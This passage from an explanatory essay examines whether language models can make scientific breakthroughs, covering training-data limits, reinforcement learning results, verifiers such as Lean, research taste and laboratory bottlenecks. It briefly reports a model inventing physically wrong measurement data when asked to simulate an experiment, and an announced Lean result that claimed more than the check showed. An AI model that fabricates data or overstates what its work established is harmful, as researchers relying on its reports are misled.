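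This picture is misleading when there are many dimensions. Language models represent each piece of text by many numbers, typically 512 to 8,192 according to Kimuya and colleagues. In 1988 the mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed that among fewer than about 2^(d/2) random points in a d-dimensional ball, almost certainly none lies inside the hull of the others. For 512 dimensions that is roughly 10^77 points, far more than any training set could hold. Real text is not scattered at random, so the figure is only illustrative. But it suggests that an ordinary new sentence also falls outside the hull, and models write such sentences all the time.

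The condition about time comes close to ruling out discovery by definition. A discovery first becomes available after the training text ends, so the condition places every discovery out of reach, whatever the model does. The same would be true for a scientist who had read everything published up to last year.

The condition about causes is more persuasive, because a model that has often read that dropped objects fall may still be unable to work out what happens in an unfamiliar apparatus. Kimuya and colleagues support it with constraints they derive from how language models work. Most of these constraints describe a model that has only been pretrained to predict the next word and that answers without intermediate work. Many systems in use in late 2026 also go through reinforcement learning, reason at length in text, and call tools.

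| Premise | For a bare next-word predictor | With long reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot plan or backtrack | True of each single prediction | Mostly fails: the model can write a plan, notice an error and start again |
| Training rewards plausible text, not true text | Largely true | Fails where a verifier decides which answers earn a reward |
| The model cannot simulate the physical world | Disputed | Weaker: the model can run a simulator |
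| Information outside the prompt and the training text is out of reach | True | Mostly fails: the model can search, read and keep notes |
| The model does not know what it does not know | Often true | Survives in part: a separate check catches some errors and misses others |
| What the model proposes depends on its training data | True | Survives, though the data now include its own scored attempts |
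| Some questions are beyond any computer | True | True, but equally true of every other computer |

The paper describes reinforcement learning as training on human preferences, where people rank answers and the model learns to produce the kind they like. This differs from training against a verifier. The paper also concedes that a model that set up a problem and passed it to a circuit simulator would get past the convex-hull condition, but says it would "no longer be a pure LLM" (large language model). The claimed horizon therefore applies only to the language model, not to a system that combines it with tools. Lucas similarly protected his conclusion by narrowing the meaning of "machine".

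The paper's experiment tests something narrower than discovery. Kimuya and colleagues measured a circuit in which diodes limit the voltage during a short circuit, then asked a "GPT-5.2 class" model to write a simulation script that would generate data for the same experiment. In one version the model was given only the nominal voltages and currents, and in another it was given the full procedure and parts list.

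Both sets of invented data were physically wrong. Real readings of voltage and current have separate errors, so they deviate from Ohm's law by a few thousandths of an ohm. The script written from nominal values calculated one quantity from the other, so its data deviated by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is rounding error. Even with the full procedure, the model placed every reading below 0.3 volts, missing the range in which the diodes matter.

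This failure is a serious warning against treating a model's invented data as evidence. But the model was asked to make up measurements of an apparatus it could not touch, and no physicist attempted the same task for comparison. A good physicist would probably refuse and run the experiment. Once someone asked for the missing noise, adding it would take a line or two of code. One model, already old by November 2026, failed on one circuit, which does not support the paper's claim that no amount of scaling can move a language model past the horizon.

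A weaker version of the argument still holds, because a system has to propose an idea before anything can check it, and what it is likely to propose depends on what it learned from. The question is then how much probability a model assigns to ideas that are both new and true.

### Facts that appear only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) turn that question into a calculation in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They start from the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

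Suppose an ecologist identifies 10,000 moths, and 1,200 of them belong to species she caught only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next moth belongs to a new species is 1,200 / 10,000, or 12%. This is because if she set aside one of her moths at random and treated it as not yet caught, its species would be new to her only if she had caught no others like it. That is true of 1,200 of the 10,000 moths. The 12% is an estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything not yet observed. It does not give the number of unseen species or describe what they look like.

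The statements in a language model's training text correspond to the moths, and a statement that occurs exactly once is called a "monofact". In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the monofact rate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination, the confident production of false statements. If a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, about 12% of its output must be statements that were not in its training text. In their setting every unseen statement was about equally unlikely to be true, so nearly all of that output was false. Uzunoglu and colleagues observe that any discoveries must also be among that 12%.

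They therefore add a frontier of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. Each has a probability of being true somewhere between two values, α and β. If the probability is one half for all of them, the model can expect one discovery for every hallucination on the frontier. If it is one tenth, the model can expect one for every nine. Their main theorem then sets an upper limit:

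expected share of output that is new and true ≤ β × (μ + c + s)

Here μ is the monofact rate and c is the calibration error, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies. The last term, s, allows for chance variation in the sample. It equals √(3 ln(3/δ) / N) for N training documents, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, s is about 0.035. If μ = 0.12, c = 0.02 and β = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 × (0.12 + 0.02 + 0.035), or just under 9% of the output.

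A companion theorem gives a minimum, which also depends on α and on how much of the model's unseen output misses the frontier. If α = 0.1 and half of that output misses the frontier, the minimum is about 0.2%. In this example, only μ and N come from counting. The other values are invented, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate.

This is the most precise version of the claim that training data limit discovery, but the limit is easy to raise. The theorem adds calibration error to the limit, and a model counts as badly calibrated if it gives true new statements more probability than their real frequency warrants. Reinforcement learning against a verifier is meant to produce that kind of shift. The theorem also describes what a model produces unprompted, with no tools and no way to select among its attempts. Mathematics is an awkward fit too, because the axioms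 already settle whether a theorem is true, even when nobody has found a proof.

The first experiment used the Materials Project, a public database of materials. The researchers gave a model a set of chemical elements, some required properties, and the crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and the model had to name the exact formula. They trained it on the November 2024 version of the database and tested it on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once from 0 to 100%, while keeping the number of examples the same.

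With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b, an openly released OpenAI model, found 21.3% of the formulas when no combination was a one-off, 22.5% when half were, and 27.8% when all were. Without the structural view it did worse, but the gain was almost the same, from 13.9% to 20.6%. To test whether one-offs help only by making a training set more varied, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that all drew on the same number of element combinations. Success still rose with the share of one-offs. A Google model, gemma-3-12b-it, showed the same trend in the main experiment.

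In the second task, the models had to find a single change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would produce a requested pattern of regulatory activity in three types of human cell. A sequence counted as a one-off if no other training example overlapped with it by more than 150 letters. The first round of training used 20,000 examples and the second used 4,000. After both rounds, both models again succeeded more often when the share of one-offs was higher. Models trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, and the trend disappeared there.

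These results count against the strict interpolation argument. The OpenAI model's knowledge ended in June 2024, yet it recovered formulas that were added to the database later. In a sample of the test materials, 72% had combinations of elements absent from the training set. But the prompt supplied the elements and properties, so the model was solving a well-defined problem, and the results are incremental in the sense used here.

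The rising curve also supports the theorem less directly than it seems to. On the later formulas, 98 to 99% of the model's output was unseen whatever the training set, so one-off facts could hardly have raised that share. Instead, more of the output was correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the later and earlier materials. On unseen materials from the earlier version, discoveries and hallucinations rose together, as the theory predicts. When the researchers trained the model on the second round's examples three or five times instead of once, the advantage of one-off facts vanished. The data seem to affect how much a model can find, but the effect depends on how engineers choose the data and train on them.

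### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning is the usual reply to the interpolation argument, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers disagreed about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear. They mostly studied training in which a program marks each answer right or wrong, and compared the trained model with the "base model" it started from.

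Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. One attempt measures reliability, and many attempts measure what the model can reach at all. The two can move in opposite directions, as an invented test with two problems shows:

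| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9% at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. The researchers concluded that this training makes existing solution paths more likely and adds no new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reached a similar conclusion and extended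 it beyond mathematics.

An early objection was that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right numerical answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that training then helps however many attempts are allowed. But lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where it is very hard to guess a program that passes a set of tests.

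Later studies mostly found the same crossover and continued to disagree about its meaning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model with 14 billion weights gained 2.1 points when allowed one attempt per problem but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% when allowed 64. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports gains and losses separately. After standard training, the model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the problems at risk are those that the base model solves only after repeated attempts. If this holds generally, it would be bad for discovery, because a breakthrough is likely to be a rare success.

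Two studies explain how training could cause the losses, and both suggest a remedy. The model typically makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and one attempt in eight succeeds. The program subtracts the average, 0.125, from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores, which gives the success a weight of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

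To fix this, they gave the model worked solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond its limit in each round, then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary training had left it 0.5 points below. This shows that the limit can move, but a teacher wrote the solutions, and no teacher can do that for a problem nobody has solved.

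Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is close to 100%. Further training on that problem therefore cannot raise pass@256 and only narrows the model's range. In their runs, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the total did not show this gain because more problems were lost.

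They then shifted training towards problems the model had failed to solve in eight attempts, and scored failures so that the model learned to avoid its own mistakes. On a 2025 olympiad-qualifying exam, pass@256 rose from 53.3% for the base model to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On their other three tests, the gain was between zero and 0.4 percentage points.

Solving a problem that had defeated 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model gained a new ability, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Researchers can also interpret the same result in opposite ways. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that their small model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. They took this as proof that the knowledge was there all along, while others would count it as an expansion of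 the model's abilities. Their better evidence is that the model's internal activity revealed planted reasoning mistakes about equally well throughout training.

The underlying difficulty is that a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible text, so in that sense training never adds anything. In practice, raising a success rate from one in a million to one in ten matters as much as adding an ability, because nobody will read a million attempts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), which presents both sides, describes the process as moving probability. The dispute is then about how far training can move it, and for which problems.

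Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion weights and problems with known answers, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest systems of late 2026. They also compare the trained model's output with the base model's, not with human writing. A base model can produce an argument that no person has written, perhaps once in 10,000 attempts. That argument is still new even if training only makes it common enough for someone to notice.

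### Whether model ideas cluster

A model may be able to reach an unusual idea but rarely propose it. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploration, which tests uncertain candidates that a search can already reach, from discovery, which changes what the search can reach. A language model tends to propose candidates that look plausible given what it learned, but plausibility is a poor guide to whether a molecule will bind or a design will work.

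Proponents of a ceiling cite a 2024 comparison by Si and colleagues that found language models' research proposals more novel than human experts' proposals, but less diverse and less feasible. A judge may find a single proposal novel even if the same few ideas recur across several hundred. If they do recur, a thousand proposals from one model may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent guesses.

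This is evidence that the proposals resemble each other, but only indirect evidence that they sit near the centre of the existing literature, because they could cluster somewhere new. To find out, someone would have to measure the distances between model ideas and published papers, much as Li and colleagues did between fields. Closeness to the literature would not by itself count against the proposals, since disruptive papers in Li and colleagues' data tended to draw on neighbouring fields.

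Some of the clustering comes from how people use the models. When Uzunoglu and colleagues gave a model only the chemical elements in a material, its 16 attempts contained an average of 13.67 different formulas, and at least one attempt was right for 13.9% of the materials. When the prompt also included a complete line of reasoning towards the answer, the average fell to 1.39 different formulas, and at least one attempt was right for 97.3% of the materials. A model's ideas may therefore be similar because the prompt had already settled most of the question.

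Results from outside the model can also redirect its guesses. Yu and colleagues paired a language model with a statistical model that learns from each result and estimates which candidates are worth testing next. In an antibody-design task with 200 evaluations, the average binding energy was 18.2% lower (lower is better) than when the language model only reflected on earlier results. The search found better designs, but the score doesn't show whether it reached kinds of design that had been out of reach.

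### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun is the best-known scientist who thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, led AI research at Meta for years, and left at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of system. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to that goal, the French business publication Alliancy reported.

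In 2021 LeCun co-wrote a paper arguing that, in high-dimensional data, new examples almost never fall inside the convex hull of old ones, so successful learning systems extrapolate all the time. He objects instead to what the models learn and how they produce answers. Like Hassabis, he thinks that text leaves out much of what people learn from the physical world, so a system that predicts text lacks a model of how the world responds to actions and therefore cannot really plan. He proposes systems that learn from video and other sensory data, predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail, and choose actions by comparing those predictions.

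In talks since 2023, he has also used a calculation about errors. If each word has a chance e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, and the errors are independent, then an answer of n words stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 1% and n = 500, that probability is less than 1%.

The best reply is that the calculation assumes errors cannot be repaired. If a system catches and corrects 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance of a correct 500-word answer rises to about 95%. Long reasoning gives a model room to make corrections, and an outside checker makes them more dependable. A proof as long as the Riemann proof could not have passed Lean's checks if errors just accumulated, regardless of who deserves credit for its ideas.

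The reply is weaker for discoveries about the physical world, where no check is as strict as Lean and a mistaken view of cause and effect may cause errors in every later step. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, surveys AI across the sciences and claims that human researchers "no longer necessarily provide the primary knowledge and creative contributions". But he also lists remaining limits, including that AI still invents facts and needs human oversight.

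Even if LeCun is right that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, they could still have breakthrough ideas. A system could be worse than a child at predicting how a tower of blocks will fall and still find a new connection between two areas of mathematics. LeCun's view also doesn't imply a ceiling for AI in general, since he is trying to build an alternative to language models. His distinction between the two has become harder to apply, because developers now train the same systems on images and video, connect them to simulators and let them act through tools. If one of those systems proposed an important new theory in physics, people would disagree about whether it still counted as a language model.

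## Arguments that checking, judgement, experiment and cost set a ceiling

A system that rarely proposes a good idea can still make discoveries if something reliably picks out the good ones. Many sceptics therefore expect progress to be limited by what happens after ideas are proposed. They expect machines to produce ideas faster than anyone can check them, choose between them, test them in a laboratory or pay for the work.

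### What a checker does to a pile of guesses

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 0.9999, so the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, and the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 30,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

This calculation doesn't identify which attempt succeeded. A perfect checker could, because it rejects every wrong answer. A judge might instead accept every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. On average, 10,000 attempts will produce one right answer and 9,999 wrong ones. The judge would accept the right one and about 100 of the others, so about 99% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Making more attempts wouldn't reduce that share. From a million attempts, the judge would accept about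 100 right answers and about 10,000 wrong ones.

In general,

share of accepted answers that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the chance that an attempt is right, s is the share of right answers the judge passes, and f is the share of wrong answers the judge passes. If half of all attempts are right, the same judge looks excellent, because about 99% of the accepted answers are right. So a judge can do very well on exercises and be nearly useless for finding breakthroughs. The 82% accuracy of the answers that Aletheia's verifier let through on doctoral-level exercises would probably be much lower on problems where right answers are rare.

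Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. A second judge with the same 1% error rate would cut the 100 wrong answers to about one, and a third would leave about a 1% chance that any remain. But two language models trained on similar text may well accept the same bad argument, and then the second adds little. The attempts also have to be independent. If a model's 10,000 ideas are so similar that they amount to 100 separate guesses, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 1%.

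Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, predicts from this reasoning that AI will improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at these tasks than at others. He also notes that a machine learning model normally has to do well on new problems that resemble its training problems, whereas a scientist may care about only one unsolved problem. This difference helps AI in science, because a system can train on that problem itself, provided something can score its attempts.

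### Which fields have a checker like Lean's

The Riemann proof shows how quickly a proof can be checked. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without an error and that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. These versions are the independent judges that the arithmetic requires. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*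 (2026).

Human checking can miss errors even in mathematics. An influential 1996 paper declared a certain mathematical object impossible. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, after a new proof that the object exists.

Few other fields have anything comparable. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, compare mathematics with the search for new materials, and their comparison supplies most of this table:

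| Field | What does the checking | How long it takes | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Lean | A proof-checking program | Usually seconds | The stated theorem follows from the axioms |
| Compilers, chips, cryptography | Formal verification | Depends on the design | The design meets its written specification |
| Materials, by calculation | A quantum-mechanical simulation | Hours | The material is probably stable, by an indirect measure |
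| Materials, by synthesis | Chemists in a laboratory | Up to months | Something that a scientist must still interpret |
| New concepts and questions | Expert opinion | Often years | The field has come to accept the idea |

The boundary of the first row is moving. A September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity pointed out that people had put few computer science theorems into Lean, probably because the formal versions would be far longer than the human ones. Algebraic geometry had a similar gap until that autumn, when the start-up Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of checked code. That is about 2,000 lines per page, which few human teams would have had the patience to write.

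Lean checks only the statement in the file, so people can still misreport what it has confirmed. In October 2026 a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thought the code did contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit makes a more serious complaint about an OpenAI result in physics. He argues that the Lean-checked theorem establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the problem specifically excludes. If he is right, the announcement claimed too much even though Lean checked the theorem correctly.

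Judges who check ideas by opinion reject some good ones and accept some bad ones. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Many colleagues were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical model would have discarded the pattern because it contradicted the literature. A judge that rejects such findings has a low value of s in the formula. If 1 idea in 10,000 is a breakthrough, a judge who passes 1% of bad ideas and only 10% of breakthroughs would accept about a thousand bad ideas for every breakthrough.

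Jeannot (2026) warns in *The Industrialization of Research* that a flood of AI-generated papers could overwhelm peer review, and that errors could compound in automated systems that build on their own results. If a conclusion rests on ten earlier findings, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. Errors can compound in human research too, but people usually publish slowly enough for others to notice a bad result before much other work depends on it.

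### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Within days of the Riemann proof's release, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, stressed the special resources behind it in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that a large community had built over years. Marcus points out that medicine and business have nothing similar, and he thinks it "not at all obvious" that the method is as general as people hope. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little outside chess.

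Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". He adds that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Marcus says that verifiable methods have helped most in mathematics, and Yudkowsky limits his claim to things that people can test. They could agree about a drug that needs a ten-year trial. They disagree about how much important work is testable in the relevant sense, and most importantly about whether AI research is.

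Some evidence counts against the narrow version of Marcus's view. While working on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, Claude found a different result about the zeta function, the formula at the centre of the problem. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the work while Claude and another employee put it into Lean, so Lean confirmed a result Claude had already found. This doesn't show that Claude could have acquired the skill without training on checkable problems. Most sciences also have no judge nearly as good as a mathematician reading a proof.

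Engineers also use formal checking outside mathematics. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes its use on cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, and Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* mentions chip designs and French software for calculating family benefits. But in these cases the checker compares a design with a specification that somebody wrote, and cannot test whether the specification was a good idea. The Deep Blue comparison is also weak in one respect, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude writes software and essays as well as proofs. But Marcus's doubt remains, because being able to do many things doesn't mean Claude does them all as well as its best mathematics.

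Yudkowsky's claim about AI research is partly right, because some of that research can be scored quickly. Yu and colleagues tested their search method on a task in which a system rewrites the program that trains a small neural network, and the score measures how well the network then predicts text. The method improved the score about 2.4 times as much as a language model that only reflected on its earlier results. A person can run many such trials cheaply. Finding out whether a change still helps in a system of the largest size costs far more, because someone has to train one. And no benchmark can measure whether an entirely new kind of system is worth ten years of work. "AI research" therefore covers tasks from nearly every row of the table, and success at the quick ones may not extend to the slow ones.

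Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that the Riemann proof is harder than the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field, and that raw intelligence therefore no longer holds AI back. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying that models will clearly be intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research". As a precedent, he cites models that began to excel in late 2024 at a school mathematics competition whose hardest problems he considers harder than everyday engineering. Over the next two years, developers supplied the knowledge and practical skills the models needed to do the engineering too.

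That precedent is evidence for transfer with a delay, but software has tests that a program can run in seconds. Ranking problems by difficulty ignores how people find out that an answer is wrong. Wang partly concedes this in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, where he lists what remains as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Those make up much of a chemist's job. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

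Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with Yudkowsky that leaps in mathematics will soon lead to leaps in AI research. He also observes that very strong research ability arrived before broad competence in the real world, although companies were training for both. He calls this order a coincidence, but the checker argument predicts it, since proofs are far easier to score than errands. A comparable result in a field with slow and ambiguous checks would be strong evidence against Marcus. If models kept failing at AI research even where results can be scored quickly, that would cast serious doubt on Yudkowsky's claim.

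### Choosing what to try

When there are too many ideas to check, researchers have to choose among them. Research taste is the skill of judging, before the results are known, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate ideas, one of which is excellent, and can test only 20. If it picks at random, it has a 0.2% chance of testing the excellent one. If a researcher with good taste first narrows the field to 100 without losing the excellent idea, the chance rises a hundredfold, to 20%.

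As of November 2026, people still supplied much of this judgement. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes human researchers setting the agenda and providing the initial strategies, even in the month of the Riemann proof.

Bisht and colleagues think the design of present systems explains this. Their example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid in batteries. A generator can propose materials that optimise any property a user names, but someone must first decide whether the field's real obstacle is conductivity, stability where the material meets the electrode, or manufacturing cost. They worry that researchers choose whatever is easiest to measure. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI adoption reduced the collective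 range of topics studied by 4.63%. This pattern reflects how people use AI, so it is better evidence about incentives than about what a machine could learn to choose.

In one study, 12 leading models from four providers tended to converge on similar hypotheses in two scientific fields. The researchers blame training that rewards answers human raters prefer, because raters tend to like what already sounds right. If that is the cause, having one model rank another's ideas would add little independent judgement.

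Some evidence suggests that training can produce taste. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether a model could pick which of two AI research ideas with the same goal would perform better in experiments, where guessing would be right half the time. On ideas about language processing, human experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time and the trained system 64.4%. The system reached 77% on the full test set, while leading models without the special training did no better than chance. Training on a few thousand past comparisons therefore taught a useful amount of a skill that did not come automatically with general ability.

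In an older example from chemistry, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model on a laboratory's records, including unpublished failed attempts. The model was better than experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making a family of crystals. Bisht and colleagues take this to show what published papers leave out. Laboratories could help fill this gap by recording their failures and training models on them. Some practical knowledge is harder to recover. An experienced chemist, for example, may sense that a curve looks too clean without being able to explain why.

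Carina Hong, Axiom's founder and chief executive, told TechCrunch that one of the company's Lean experts at first taught its agents a human sense of taste, and that over time the agents picked it up on their own. She is describing her own product, and her claim concerns how to organise formal mathematics.

All of this evidence is about taste within an established field, where past results show which choices worked. There are far fewer breakthroughs to learn from, and early judgements of them are often wrong. A model trained in 1983 on the opinions of leading crystallographers would have learned to reject Shechtman's pattern. Developers could instead train on how ideas turned out decades later, but they would have little data, and methods that worked in one century may not suit the next. In late 2026 it was still unclear whether models could be trained to have this kind of taste.

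### Waiting for the laboratory

Experiments limit discovery even when an AI has good judgement about which ideas to test. The proof checker Lean could check 10,000 short proofs in an afternoon. But if making and testing one material takes two months, a laboratory with ten benches can test only 60 materials a year, and would need about 167 years to test 10,000.

How much a machine speeds up a project depends on how the project's time is split between thinking and waiting for experiments. If experiments take 80% of the time and the machine makes the thinking instantaneous, the project finishes only 1.25 times as fast. If experiments take 20%, it finishes five times as fast. Experiments on cells may have to wait for the cells to divide, and a trial of whether a drug extends life by five years takes at least five years. More lab benches allow more experiments at once, but they don't shorten any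 single experiment.

But these figures assume that better thinking wouldn't change the experiments, and often it would. If a simulation could raise the chance of success per material from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the same ten benches would have about a 45% chance of success in one year. Yu and colleagues designed their search method to save experiments in this way. The saving depends on the simulation's accuracy, and a simulation based on current theory is least reliable for the materials that would overturn that theory.

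Some breakthroughs also need no new experiment, as special relativity shows. A machine might find similar opportunities in results that people have published but not understood. It would then be hard to persuade physicists to spend time on a new account if existing data cannot distinguish it from the old one. VentureBeat's list for November 2026 illustrates the contrast with mathematics, as it contains a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis but only a "candidate" framework for a quantum theory of gravity.

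The time that laboratory work takes is therefore a reason to expect a ceiling on the rate of discovery in some sciences, but not on the ideas themselves, since a correct hypothesis is correct before anyone tests it. Slow experiments can also limit how much feedback a system gets. An agent working in mathematics can learn from thousands of failed proofs in a day, while one working in chemistry may get a few dozen corrections in a year. Ding and Li (2025), whom Bisht and colleagues cite, found that language models in simulated discovery tasks could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis.

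### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have a more general reason to expect slowing. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth = research productivity × research effort

Growth is the yearly percentage improvement in something, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Effort is the number of researchers, adjusted for what their skills cost. Productivity is growth per unit of effort.

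Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, or roughly 35% growth a year. Research effort grew about 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity, meaning growth per unit of effort, fell to about one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. They also found declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

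AI could supply much more effort, since a company can run many copies of a model. Suppose it multiplied effort by ten and effort then stayed at that level. Growth would be ten times as fast at first. But if discoveries get harder because earlier ones used up the easier ideas, faster progress would make them harder sooner. Assuming the 13-year halving, growth would return to its old rate after about 17 years, by which time the field would have made as much progress as in about 43 years at the old pace. These figures are only illustrative, but they show a large burst followed by a slowdown rather than a ceiling. Effort would have to keep rising to keep growth high.

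The cause of the decline affects how much it would limit machines. If ideas are harder to find because people took the easy ones first, machines face the same problem. The economist Benjamin Jones has proposed a different cause, a "burden of knowledge", in which each generation must learn more before it can contribute, so researchers start later and specialise more narrowly. A language model trained on text from every field would escape much of that burden. Both causes probably contribute, and the overall figures don't separate them.

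The finding is also weaker evidence about breakthroughs than about steady improvement. Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth in areas such as chip density, where the goal stays the same for decades, and found that progress within a given line of research gets harder. A breakthrough idea, in the sense used here, opens a new line, where productivity may be high again because nobody has worked on it. We can infer much less from their results about how often such new lines appear.

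### Data, computing and money

The remaining argument is that AI will become too expensive to improve. Progress would then stop without having reached a ceiling, but if it stopped before AI's first breakthrough, AI would have no breakthroughs until progress resumed.

Data is one possible limit. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, where a token is a word or part of one. If trends continued, they expected developers to run out between 2026 and 2032. One reply is that machines can generate their own training material wherever a checker can verify it. According to Understanding AI, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof probably exceed all the Lean code that humans have written. That reply works well for mathematics and software, but it is much weaker for history, medicine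 and other fields without such a checker.

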